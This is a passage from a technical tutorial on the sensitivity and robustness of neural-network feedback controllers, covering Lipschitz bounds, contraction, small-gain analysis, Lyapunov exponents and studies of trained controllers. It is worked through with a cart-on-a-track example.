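where W₁ contains the first-layer weights, W₂ contains the output weights, and D(y) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The cart's network has first-layer weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and output weights (0.3, −0.3, 0.6, −0.6). At a reading of 0.30, the first and third units are on, so J = 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.9. At a reading of −0.10, only the second unit is on, so J = (−0.3) × (−1) = 0.3.

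The Jacobian covers one input at a time. The Lipschitz constant covers a region, and is the smallest L for which

‖π(y₁) − π(y₂)‖ ≤ L·‖y₁ − y₂‖ for every y₁ and y₂ in the region.

A global Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, while a local one covers a smaller region, such as a ball around one measurement. If the region contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant L equals the largest norm of the Jacobian J in that region. The norm of J is the greatest factor by which J stretches a change in the input.

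Some networks have no global Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that dot-product self-attention, the central operation of transformers, has none because its slope grows with the size of the input. Vision-language-action models are usually transformers, so only local constants make sense for them. Even these can be hard to bound usefully. One formula quoted in the paper contains the factor n(n + 1), where n is the number of image patches and words. With 256 patches, that factor alone is about 66,000 for a single attention layer.

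### Units, scaling and norms

The value of a Lipschitz constant depends on its units. Suppose a pendulum controller's command changes by 2 volts per metre of cart position and by 10 volts per radian of pendulum angle. The norm of its Jacobian is √(2² + 10²) = 10.2. If the angle is measured in degrees instead, the second slope becomes 0.17 volts per degree and the norm falls to 2.0, although the controller is the same.

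Scaling each measurement by its largest expected error removes this problem. If position errors reach 1 centimetre and angle errors reach 0.02 radians, the two slopes become 0.02 and 0.20 volts per unit of deviation, whatever the original units.

The choice of norm also matters, because it determines which combinations of errors count as equally large. The Euclidean norm limits the errors' combined size and gives 0.201 volts here. If both errors can reach their limits at once, the maximum norm is more suitable, and the two effects add up to 0.22 volts. The two results differ little for two measurements, but for n measurements they can differ by a factor of up to √n, or 224 for a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels.

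### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, each with its own Jacobian. The network's global constant is the largest Jacobian norm among the patterns that occur over some region of inputs. The cart's network has 16 possible patterns, and four of them occur over more than a single point, so a person can check them by hand. Xu and Tran's pendulum controller has 46 hidden units, which allow up to about 70 trillion patterns.

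Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. For three-layer networks, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025).

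These are worst-case results, and controllers that take few measurements are among the easier cases. The same paper shows, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of inputs. Scaman and Virmaux consider a simple grid search efficient for up to about five inputs. For somewhat larger ReLU networks, integer programming can find the exact constant in some norms, but it may take impractically long. Engineers therefore usually work with lower or upper bounds on the constant.

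### Lower bounds from sampling and search

The simplest way to estimate the network's maximum slope is to compute the norm of J at many inputs and keep the largest value. Each value is a slope the network has at some input, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

How far sampling underestimates the steepest slope depends on where the samples come from. The cart's reading exceeded 0.25 only at the first step of its nominal run, so an engineer who samples a log recorded after the cart has settled will find a slope of 0.3 everywhere. When the network has more inputs, even samples from the whole range can miss a steep region. With four measurements, a steep region that spans a tenth of each range fills one ten-thousandth of the input space, and 10,000 random samples have a 37 percent chance of missing it.

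Searching for sensitive inputs can improve on random sampling. Luo and colleagues use gradient-based optimisation to find inputs where the norm of J is larger. This requires smooth activation functions, because J is constant within each linear piece of a ReLU network and the optimiser has no gradient to follow. For ReLU networks, an adversarial search can instead look for the input change of a given size that alters the command most.

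Another method, CLEVER, fits a probability distribution to the largest sampled slopes and extrapolates to its upper end. This estimate may be closer to the true constant, but it can be too high or too low, so it isn't a bound.

### The product of layer norms

An upper bound has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. The cheapest one multiplies the norms of the weight matrices:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖.

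This holds because each matrix stretches a change by at most its norm, and a ReLU never stretches it further. For the cart, the two norms are √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 and √(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.36) = 0.949. Their product is 1.90, more than twice the true constant of 0.9.

The product is exact only if the change leaving each layer points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. The change usually points in another direction, and the ReLUs also remove part of it. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that in an idealised network with random directions, the product is too high by a factor of about π for each layer of activations, or about 100 for five layers of weights.

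Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, make the bound even looser. The factor for each block is then one plus the constant of its inner part, so 30 blocks with an inner constant of 1 give a product of 2³⁰, about a billion. Engineers can avoid estimating the constant by building a network to have a given one, although such a network can represent fewer functions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses this approach.

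### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, get a tighter bound by analysing the layers together. Their method, LipSDP, represents each activation function φ only by its slope restriction:

0 ≤ (φ(b) − φ(a)) / (b − a) ≤ 1 for any two different inputs a and b.

ReLU, tanh and sigmoid all satisfy it. If a unit's input changes by Δv and its output by Δz, the restriction means that Δz lies between 0 and Δv, so the product Δz(Δv − Δz) is never negative. For a network with one hidden layer, the method finds the smallest ρ for which some non-negative multipliers tᵢ satisfy

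‖Δu‖² ≤ ρ‖Δy‖² − 2 Σ tᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ)

for all Δy and Δz, where Δv = W₁Δy and Δu = W₂Δz. The sum is never negative, so ‖Δu‖² ≤ ρ‖Δy‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on the constant. Finding ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

For the cart, ρ is 3.24 and the bound is 1.80, only slightly better than 1.90, because LipSDP doesn't use the biases, which determine where each unit switches on. The cart's first and second units are never on together, but with different biases all four could be on at once, and the slope would be 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.80. So no method that leaves out the biases can give a lower valid bound for these weights.

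The version used here, LipSDP-Neuron, has one multiplier per unit. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but looser, and gives a bound of 1.85 for the cart. A third version, LipSDP-Network, adds constraints between pairs of units, but these constraints can be false, so its result is not guaranteed. They require that when two units' inputs change by the same amount, their outputs do too. When the cart's reading rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the inputs of the first and third units both rise by 0.1, but only the first unit's output changes.

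Fazlyab and colleagues report that their LipSDP bounds almost match the true constants of networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They compared the bounds with the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. The norm is a lower bound if some input switches every unit on, but not in general. For the cart it is 1.80, twice the true constant, so their comparison doesn't establish how tight the LipSDP bounds are.

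Computing time limits the method to fairly small networks. LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for a layer of 3,000. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative method with polynomial running time, but much less scalable than the norm product. The running time hardly matters for a pendulum controller with 46 units, but becomes a problem for a network that processes images.

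### Faster and local bounds

For a deep network, LipSDP solves one large problem that covers every layer. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, build on their earlier method ECLipsE, which splits this problem into a chain of small ones. Each step passes a matrix summarising the layers so far to the next, so computing time grows only in proportion to depth.

The newer method also uses the input region. For each unit, it calculates how far the unit's input can move from its value at the centre of the region. If a ReLU's input stays positive, the ReLU's slope is 1, and if the input stays negative, the slope is 0. Either is more precise than LipSDP's range of 0 to 1. The method can also bound the effect of one measurement on one command, which keeps volts per metre separate from volts per radian.

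For the cart, a local bound over readings from 0.3 to 0.5 is exactly 0.9, because the same two units are on throughout. Over readings from −0.24 to 0.24, either the first or the second unit may be on, so the bound is 0.6, twice the true value. Bounding the two sides of zero separately lowers the bound to 0.3.

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on random ReLU networks with five inputs and two outputs. These are the results for 20 layers of up to 60 units, with a region of radius 1 for the local methods:

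| Method | Region | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | All inputs | 2,694 | Not reported |
| LipSDP-Neuron | All inputs | 1.6 | 211 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | All inputs | 4.3 | 102 s |
| ECLipsE | All inputs | 4.8 | 37 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | All inputs | 24.1 | 0.04 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate version | Radius 1 | 3.8 | 55 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, intermediate version | Radius 1 | 4.7 | 23 s |
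| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, fastest version | Radius 1 | 22.6 | 0.3 s |

LipSDP-Neuron gave the tightest bound here, even though it covers all inputs, because the local methods lose some accuracy by solving the problem layer by layer. With 25 layers the order reversed. The most accurate local version gave a bound of 0.002 in 36 seconds, while LipSDP-Neuron gave 7.9 in 417 seconds. Local methods have a large advantage where the network is almost flat over the region. Any valid upper bound for all inputs is also valid locally, so an engineer can compute several bounds and keep the lowest.

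Smaller regions give tighter bounds. For a five-layer network with a norm product of 67, the most accurate version gave a bound of 9.2 at radius 1, 0.95 at radius 1/25 and 0.235 at radius 1/625. The norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is a lower bound on the true constant, is also 0.235, so that last bound must be exact. At radius 1, the true constant could be between 0.235 and 9.2. The fastest version's bound never fell below 10.3.

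The paper's formula for the upper limit on a tanh unit's slope omits the case where the unit's input range includes zero. The limit must be 1 in that case, so anyone applying the method to a tanh network should check how the software calculates slopes.

### What a wrong estimate would lead an engineer to do

Suppose the cart's motor wears out quickly if errors in the reading change the command by more than 0.018. The engineer can divide this limit by the sensitivity to find the largest allowable reading error.

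| Estimate | Sensitivity | Allowed reading error |
|---|---|---|
| Samples within ±0.25 | 0.3 | 6.0 cm |
| True constant | 0.9 | 2.0 cm |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1.80 | 1.0 cm |
| Norm product | 1.90 | 0.95 cm |

An engineer who relies on the samples may buy a sensor with errors of up to 6 centimetres. Near the ends of the track, those errors would change the command by up to 0.054, three times the limit. An engineer who uses the norm product would pay for a sensor twice as accurate as necessary, or reject a controller that would have worked.

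In a deep network, the norm product can make the calculation useless. For the 20-layer network above, it would require a sensor about 1,700 times more accurate than the LipSDP bound would. It is therefore best to report both a lower and an upper bound, because the gap between them shows how uncertain the estimate is.

### What the constant leaves out

Even the exact constant does not measure whether a command is right. Reversing the signs of the cart controller's four output weights leaves the constant at 0.9, but the controller then drives the cart off the track.

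The direction of an error matters too. With a perfect sensor, a cart at 0.25 receives a command of 0.075 and moves to 0.200. If the reading is 5 centimetres too high, the command rises by 0.045, which is harmless because the cart moves closer to the centre, to 0.155. If the reading is 5 centimetres too low, the command falls by only 0.015, but the cart ends the step farther out, at 0.215.

Because the constant is a maximum, a rare input can determine it as easily as a common one. It also compares commands at a single moment, so it does not distinguish a brief error from a permanent one, and it does not include how the plant responds.

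The constant also doesn't account for how much change the task can tolerate. Xu and Sivaranjani compared two networks that recognise handwritten digits, one of them trained to have smaller slopes. When they searched for harmful image changes, the ratio of the networks' average local bounds poorly predicted the ratio of their failure rates. For changes of size 1/256, the bounds were 17.5 for the ordinary network and 7.4 for the other, but the networks failed on almost the same share of images, 1.95 and 1.87 percent. For changes of size 1/2, the bounds were closer, at 78.7 and 60.0, but the failure rates were further apart, at 9.65 and 4.25 percent.

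### Camera images

For a camera image, the size of an input change is usually the Euclidean distance between two lists of pixel values, which corresponds poorly to physical changes. For example, a camera with a 60-degree field of view might produce an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, showing a white square 20 pixels wide on a black background. A turn of about 0.27 degrees shifts the square by one pixel. This switches 40 pixels between black and white, so the distance is √40 = 6.3. A turn of 5.4 degrees shifts the square by its full width, and the distance is √800 = 28.3. A turn of 27 degrees gives the same distance, because the old and new squares don't overlap in either case. Brightening the background by an eighth of the full range also gives about 28.

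Current bounds also cover only tiny changes. For the digit network with smaller slopes, Xu and Sivaranjani's local bounds guaranteed an unchanged answer for image changes of up to 0.012 on average, six times the limit given by the norm product. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, that is 0.0004 per pixel, about a ninth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. This is far too small to cover the change in an image when the camera turns by 2 degrees.

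The alternative is to measure along the physical parameter itself. Let I(θ) be the image that the camera takes at angle θ. The sensitivity to a turn of Δ degrees is

S = ‖π(I(θ + Δ)) − π(I(θ))‖ / Δ.

To measure the network's sensitivity to camera angle, an engineer freezes a simulated scene, renders it at two angles that differ by Δ, and compares the network's commands. The result is a change in command per degree, which the engineer can compare with a maintenance log. It depends only on the image changes that turning the camera produces, not on the worst possible pixel pattern. Trying several values of Δ helps, because a large step can hide a sudden jump between the two angles, while a very small one may leave the image unchanged. With only two or three physical parameters, such as camera angle and lighting, testing a fine grid of values is practical.

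This approach also separates changes that should alter the command from those that shouldn't. If the camera moves but the robot and objects do not, the correct command usually stays the same, so the ideal sensitivity to that change is zero. If an object moves, the command has to change. A low constant measured with respect to pixels restricts both responses. The training penalty that Huang and colleagues applied to pairs of viewpoints reduced only the response to camera movement.

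These measurements are still samples, so they give a lower bound on the sensitivity to a turn. They apply only to the rendered scenes, and the quality of the simulator's images limits their accuracy.

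## How feedback amplifies or damps a change

The same network can make a sensor error harmless on one plant and dangerous on another. Near the centre of the track, the cart's network has a slope of 0.3, and an offset e moves the resting place by 1.5e. If the factor 1.1 became 0.5, so that the plant moved halfway back to the centre by itself at every step, the shift would be only 0.3e/(1 − 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.375e. With a factor of 1.25 the shift would be 6e, and with 1.3 the cart would no longer settle near the centre. The network's Lipschitz constant is 0.9 in all these cases, so the engineer also has to measure the closed loop.

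### Following a change from step to step

Let p be a quantity that may deviate, such as the sensor offset or the motor gain. Plant and controller together follow a single rule,

next x = F(x, p).

The trajectory sensitivity at step t is sₜ = ∂xₜ/∂p, the change in the state per unit of change in p. Differentiating the rule gives

sₜ₊₁ = Aₜsₜ + Bₜ, where Aₜ = ∂F/∂x and Bₜ = ∂F/∂p at step t.

The term Aₜsₜ carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and Bₜ adds the direct effect of the current one. If the controller reads the state directly, then

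Aₜ = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)·J,

where f is the plant's own rule, u is the command and J is the network's Jacobian. The network's slope therefore matters only in combination with the plant's response.

For the cart's sensor offset, with b = 1 and a network slope of k at the current reading, the equation becomes

sₜ₊₁ = (1.1 − k)sₜ − k.

The sensitivity starts at 0. The first reading in the nominal run is 0.30, where the slope is 0.9, so s₁ = −0.9. After that the slope is 0.3, and the sensitivity goes to −1.02, −1.12 and −1.19, approaching −0.3/0.2 = −1.5. One extra centimetre of offset therefore moves the cart by 0.9 centimetres after one step and by 1.5 centimetres once it has settled.

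This calculation needs only the derivatives along one simulated run. But it covers only that run and very small changes, so an engineer who wants a limit for many starting states or larger changes needs a different method.

### Contraction

A closed loop is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed rate. In discrete time, the distance between them shrinks at every step by at least a factor c, with c below 1. If a disturbance also pushes one trajectory away by up to d at each step, then

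distance after t steps ≤ cᵗ × starting distance + d(1 − cᵗ)/(1 − c).

The effect of the starting point dies out, and the effect of the disturbance never exceeds d/(1 − c). *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) proves the continuous-time version, in which the limit is the disturbance divided by the contraction rate. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) uses a limit of the same form for the resting place, which moves by at most the input gain divided by the contraction rate. Near the centre of the track, the cart has an input gain of 0.3 and a discrete contraction rate of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the limit is again 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.

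With several state variables, whether the combined error shrinks at every step depends on how the engineer measures it. Suppose a loop halves the position and velocity errors at every step, but also adds twice the velocity error to the position. A velocity error of 1 then becomes a position error of 2 and a velocity error of 0.5, so the combined error grows at first. If the engineer divides position errors by ten before combining the two, the total shrinks by at least 39 percent at every step, which proves contraction. Converting the limit back to the original units can make it up to ten times larger, and the formula of Tsukamoto and colleagues includes a factor for this.

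To prove contraction, the engineer needs a plant model and an inequality that holds throughout a region, and the trajectories must stay in that region. Even then, the trajectories may converge to undesirable behavior. In an example from the same tutorial, the state follows dx/dt = −x + eᵗ, and all trajectories converge to one that grows without limit.

### Why separate worst cases overstate the error

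With b = 1, the cart's loop multiplies a change by 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8 in the middle of the track and by 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 near the ends. The whole track is therefore contracting, with c = 0.8. An offset e changes the command by at most 0.9e, so the contraction formula limits the cart's error to

0.9e/(1 − 0.8) = 4.5e.

This limit is valid but three times too high, because it uses a slope of 0.3 for how firmly the network corrects the cart and a slope of 0.9 for how strongly the network passes on the sensor error. Both effects depend on the same slope, so these two values cannot occur together.

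To keep the slope the same, compare a cart that has an offset with one that has a perfect sensor, starting from the same place. The average slope k of the network between their two readings lies between 0.3 and 0.9. If the carts are at most 1.5e apart, then one step later they are at most

(1.1 − k) × 1.5e + k × e = (1.65 − 0.5k)e

apart. This is never more than 1.5e, because k is at least 0.3. The error therefore stays within 1.5e, even if the offset varies from step to step within ±e, and a cart with a constant offset reaches that limit at rest. An engineer who used 4.5 would allow offsets of only 6.7 centimetres on a track with a 30-centimetre limit, when the cart can tolerate 20.

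### The small-gain condition

Another approach treats the plant and the network as two separate blocks. Let g be the largest change in the plant's state per unit of change in its commands over a whole run, and let L be the network's Lipschitz constant. A change that goes once round the loop grows by at most gL. If gL is below 1, then the repeated trips add up to at most

1 + gL + (gL)² + … = 1/(1 − gL),

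so the loop amplifies a disturbance by a limited amount.

The plant block must have a finite gain by itself, and the cart's does not, since a single push sends the uncontrolled cart ever farther away. The engineer can solve this by moving a linear part of the controller into the plant. Writing π(y) = 0.6y + r(y) leaves a remainder r whose slope lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The rest of the loop is next x = 0.5x − 0.6e − r(x + e), which has a gain of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The loop gain is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the condition holds, and the limit on the cart's error is

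2 × (0.6 + 0.3)e/(1 − 0.6) = 4.5e.

This is the same excessive limit as before, because the calculation again loses the connection between the slope that corrects the cart and the slope that passes on the error. For readings within ±0.25, the controller is exactly 0.3y, so the engineer can move all of it into the plant. That makes the remainder zero and lowers the limit to 1.5e, but only if the readings stay in that range. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) adds a condition that keeps the readings inside the region where the Lipschitz constant holds.

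The small-gain method suits large networks because it needs only a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), the size of the inequality to solve depends on the plant and the network's last layer, but not on the number of layers. According to the same paper, the result may be too conservative because the method doesn't fully use the connection between plant and network.

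### The largest Lyapunov exponent

For a complicated simulator, an engineer may be unable to prove either condition. It is still possible to measure how quickly nearby trajectories separate. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average growth rate of a very small change:

λ = limit of (1/t) × ln(|δxₜ| / |δx₀|) as t grows.

The value λ is positive if small changes grow and negative if they die out. Near the centre of the track, the controlled cart has λ = ln 0.8 = −0.22 per step, while the uncontrolled cart has λ = ln 1.1 = 0.095 per step.

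If λ is positive, its reciprocal is the Lyapunov time, which *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless. The uncontrolled cart has a Lyapunov time of 10.5 steps. The exact horizon also depends weakly on how accurately the starting position is measured. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy extends the forecast by only ln 10/0.095, or about 24 steps.

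A chaotic system has a positive exponent, so nearby trajectories separate exponentially at first, but the distance between them stops growing because they remain within a bounded region. A chaotic walking robot might never fall, even though nobody could predict where its feet would be a minute later.

An engineer can estimate the exponent using only a simulator and long runs. However, the result is an average over the runs tested, not a limit. A loop with a negative exponent may still amplify a change greatly before damping it, and the exponent does not depend on the requirement margin.

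### What happens as the motor weakens

For any gain b from 0.4 to 1.2, the argument that gave 1.5 gives a limit of

0.3b/(0.3b − 0.1) = 3b/(3b − 1)

times the offset. The table shows what this means with the nominal offset of 5 centimetres.

| Gain b | Loop factor near the centre | Error per unit of offset | Resting distance | Extra distance per further 0.01 loss of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.9 cm | 0.2 mm |
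| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 7.5 cm | 0.4 mm |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 1.71 | 8.6 cm | 0.8 mm |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 2.25 | 11.3 cm | 2.3 mm |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 3.00 | 15.0 cm | 6.0 mm |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 6.00 | 30.0 cm | 37.5 mm |

The last column gives the slope of the resting distance at each gain, which grows a hundredfold as b falls from 1 to 0.4. At b = 0.4 the cart comes to rest on its 30-centimetre limit. An engineer who measured the slope only at the nominal gain would predict a resting distance of 9.75 centimetres from the centre, just 2.25 centimetres more than at the nominal gain. The sensitivity at the nominal gain doesn't show where the cart will reach its limit, so the engineer has to repeat the measurement across the range of gains.

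A short test could miss the problem too. With b = 0.4, the cart loses only 2 percent of its distance from the resting place at each step. If it starts at 0.25, after 50 steps it is only 11 centimetres from the centre, on the other side. The loop factor of 0.98 is a better warning, because a factor close to 1 means that errors die out slowly and can accumulate.

### Why smoother is not always safer

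A network that returns zero for every reading passes on no sensor error, but it lets the cart run off the track. An unstable plant needs a controller that responds strongly enough to changes in the readings, and a network too smooth to do this makes the system less safe.

For the cart, changes near the centre die out only if the loop factor 1.1 − bk lies between −1 and 1, so the slope k must satisfy

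0.1/b < k < 2.1/b.

The motor can't stop the cart from running away if the slope is below the lower limit, and each correction overshoots by more than the error it was correcting if the slope is above the upper limit. Both limits depend on the plant. If the gain falls from 1 to 0.3, the minimum slope rises from 0.1 to 0.33, and the network's slope of 0.3 is no longer enough.

The next table compares controllers with constant slopes, for b = 1. In the last column, the sensor error varies between −e and e in the most harmful way.

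| Network slope | Loop factor | Effect of a constant offset e | Worst effect of a varying error up to e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | None, but the cart runs away | None, but the cart runs away |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 3.0e | 3.0e |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5e | 1.5e |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2e | 1.2e |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1e | 1.1e |
| 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.07e | 3.2e |
| 2.0 | −0.9 | 1.05e | 20e |

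Halving the slope from 0.3 to 0.15 halves the network's Lipschitz constant but doubles the cart's error. Raising the slope helps up to 1.1, and after that it makes the cart vulnerable to noise. At a slope of 2.0, a 5-millimetre sensor error that changes sign at every step makes the cart swing 10 centimetres to either side. Testing with a constant offset would not reveal this, because its effect keeps falling as the slope rises.

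Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, derive a similar two-sided limit. For a plant dx/dt = a₁x + a₂u that a controller samples every Δt seconds, it is

−2/Δt < a₁ + a₂·∂π/∂x < 0.

If a₁ is positive, the plant is unstable and the controller must respond strongly enough to make the sum negative. The left-hand limit comes from sampling, so a slower control rate narrows the range of safe slopes.

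Reinforcement learning does not automatically keep a controller within these limits. The reward is averaged over all the plants in training, but each plant has its own limits, so a controller can score well overall and still be unstable on a few plants. Song, Slotine and Pham show this with a simulated robot that touches a surface with a peg. Standard training produced controllers that oscillated and drifted in some runs, by less than half a percent, an amount that is easy to overlook. The controllers drifted because a controller can earn a high reward by staying near the goal for the length of a training run, even if the loop would come to rest elsewhere. Giving the network the accumulated error as an extra input removes that incentive, because the loop can't come to rest until the measured error is zero. Song, Slotine and Pham acknowledge that it is still an open question how often trained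 controllers have such hidden instabilities.

### The inverted-pendulum experiment

Xu and Tran's October 2025 pendulum study is a physical example of how training on the wrong plant model can make a closed loop more sensitive. The controller trained on a simplified model failed in three of its five laboratory runs, although nobody touched the pendulum. In one run the pendulum fell within 5 seconds, and in another the cart left the track after about 4 seconds. In the third, the pendulum looked well balanced for 15 seconds before the cart drifted away, and the run failed after almost 30 seconds. The controller trained on the detailed model recovered more quickly from taps on one side than on the other.

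Xu and Tran took the controller trained on the simplified model and ran it on the detailed model in simulation. The motion looked much the same as in training, and the only sign of trouble was that the cart swung slightly beyond its 0.2-metre limit.

To look for the cause, they computed the trajectory's sensitivity to each physical parameter and multiplied it by the parameter's nominal value, so that masses, lengths and electrical constants were comparable. Without a controller, the omitted parameters had relatively little influence on the motion, so leaving them out seemed reasonable. But one of them, friction on the cart, ranked higher with the simplified-model controller than with the other controller. The constant relating the motor's speed to its voltage also ranked higher, second instead of fifth, so small errors in the manufacturer's figure could matter too. The other two omitted parameters,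 hinge friction and motor inertia, stayed near the bottom with either controller. A modeller who decides what to leave out by studying the plant alone can therefore miss a parameter that becomes important once the controller is running.

The results from the simulated starting states are consistent with this. The controller trained on the simplified model stabilised 33 percent of them on that model and 20 percent on the detailed model. A start counted as stable if the cart stayed within its limit for 40 seconds and the pendulum was within 0.05 radians of upright during the last second.

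The laboratory evidence is limited. Xu and Tran report no failures for the detailed-model controller, but if both controllers were equally likely to fail, there would still be an 8 percent chance (10/120) that all three failures involved the simplified-model one. The study compares only one trained network per model, so chance variation in training may explain part of the difference. The sensitivity ranking makes friction a plausible cause, but no experiment tested a controller retrained with only friction added back.

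Some gradients in the paper were computed with a fast method that adds a tiny imaginary number to a parameter and reads the derivative from the imaginary part of the result. According to the paper, this method works for smooth functions but can be unreliable for ReLU networks, which have kinks. With the controller in the loop, it gave much larger errors than automatic differentiation. Even an exact derivative can give a poor estimate of a change's effect near a kink. If the cart's reading is 0.24, the network's slope is 0.3, but an increase of 5 centimetres raises the command by 0.039, more than twice the 0.015 predicted from the slope.

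### Chaos and unwanted orbits in trained controllers

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents for controllers trained on seven simulated tasks. They changed a starting state by 0.0001, followed the change for 1,000 steps, and rescaled it every 10 steps to keep it small. With no control, the exponent was zero on every task, so any chaos came from the trained controllers.

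On simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, the common training algorithms SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents. A third algorithm, Dreamer V3, which learns its own model of the plant, produced slightly chaotic motion even on these tasks. On the four tasks with simulated walking and running robots, all three algorithms produced chaos. In one case, changing the robot's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees, an error too small for any real sensor to rule out, led to clearly different motion after 50 steps and substantially different total rewards.

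The researchers then trained Dreamer V3 with an added penalty for disagreement between several predicted futures. This reduced the walker's exponent from 0.169 to 0.065 on the task of standing still, but only from 0.161 to 0.141 on walking. On one of the pole tasks, the exponent rose. Only one of the seven tasks ended with a negative exponent.

In a later paper, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) trace part of the chaos to rewards that leave some of the robot's movements unconstrained. For example, the standard reward for a walking humanoid depends on the height, angle and speed of the torso but not on what the arms do. GIFT takes a trained controller, selects the best of 128 runs, and trains the controller further to follow that run in every measured quantity. The table gives some of the results, with a maximum reward of 1,000. PPO is another common training algorithm.

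| Algorithm and task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, humanoid walking | 0.192 | 0.003 | 920 | 940 |
| SAC, walker walking | 0.066 | 0.005 | 976 | 974 |
| PPO, walker walking | 0.046 | 0.053 | 961 | 904 |
| PPO, humanoid walking | 0.012 | 0.005 | 28 | 4 |

With SAC, a small change to the walking humanoid doubled about every 4 steps before GIFT and about every 200 steps after it. The exponent is still positive, so a change could grow roughly thirtyfold over 1,000 steps. PPO benefited less, and its exponent for the walker did not improve. The PPO humanoid had a low exponent even before GIFT, but as with the cart that receives no commands, this did not indicate good control. Its reward was 28, which means that it hardly walked.

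Trained controllers can also settle into a regular motion that never reaches the goal. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) reports a search for such motions in two simulated pendulum tasks and proves that many of them exist, using interval arithmetic, which keeps track of every rounding error. One controller, a short formula from earlier work, scored −150 on average, almost the same as a deep network's −149. Changing only the numerical method that the simulator uses to solve the equations of motion lowered the formula's average to −703, while the deep network's was −138. From some starting states, the formula kept the pendulum swinging forever instead of standing upright.

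The proofs cover time steps as short as a thousandth of a second, fifty times shorter than in training. Shorter steps follow the real physics more closely, so these orbits are more likely to occur on a real pendulum than the good behaviour at the training step. The deep network did better, but on the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, Cyranka and colleagues proved that it has small oscillations that never die out. By searching with shorter time steps, they also found runs in which the speed kept growing. Repeating a test with a different solver and a shorter time step is an easy way to look for such problems, since neither change alters the physics.

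### Using sensitivity to steer simulations

Sensitivity can also guide the search for unusual behaviour. *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) uses the inverse sensitivity, which is the change in the starting state needed to move the state at time t by a chosen amount. Near the centre of the track, any change in the cart's starting position shrinks to 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 of its size after ten steps, so moving the final position by 1 centimetre requires moving the starting position by 9.3 centimetres.

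For a complex system, NExG trains a second neural network to estimate the direction of this change from simulated runs. The user picks a target state and a time, and the program simulates one run and measures how far it ends from the target. The program then shifts the starting state in the estimated direction by an amount that should close part of the gap. After one or more shifts, it simulates again to correct accumulated errors. With a perfect estimate, closing a tenth of the remaining gap per simulation would take 45 simulations to reduce a distance of 0.43 to the threshold of 0.004. On one benchmark, the program took 52 simulations.

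On 20 benchmark systems with two to six state variables, NExG finished at an average of 0.3 to 3.9 percent of the original distance from the target. An earlier version, NeuralExplorer, finished at 4.3 to 22.5 percent and usually needed more simulations. The target can also be a state that violates a requirement. On one system with four state variables, NExG averaged 5 simulations and a requirement margin of −0.005, where a negative margin means a violation. S-TaLiRo, a widely used guided random search tool, averaged 88 simulations and a margin of +0.01. These counts leave out the 440 runs NExG needed for training on each system, so the method saves work only if the engineer searches the same system many times.

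The proof that the method gets close to the target requires the relative error of its estimates to be smaller than the ratio of the least to the greatest factor by which the loop stretches a change. If some changes grow 100 times more than others, the error must stay below 1 percent, but the trained networks had average errors of 4 to 17 percent. In a chaotic loop, the gap between the least and greatest stretch widens as the run goes on, and Goyal and colleagues warn that the search can then fail badly.

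## Searching for the smallest change that causes failure

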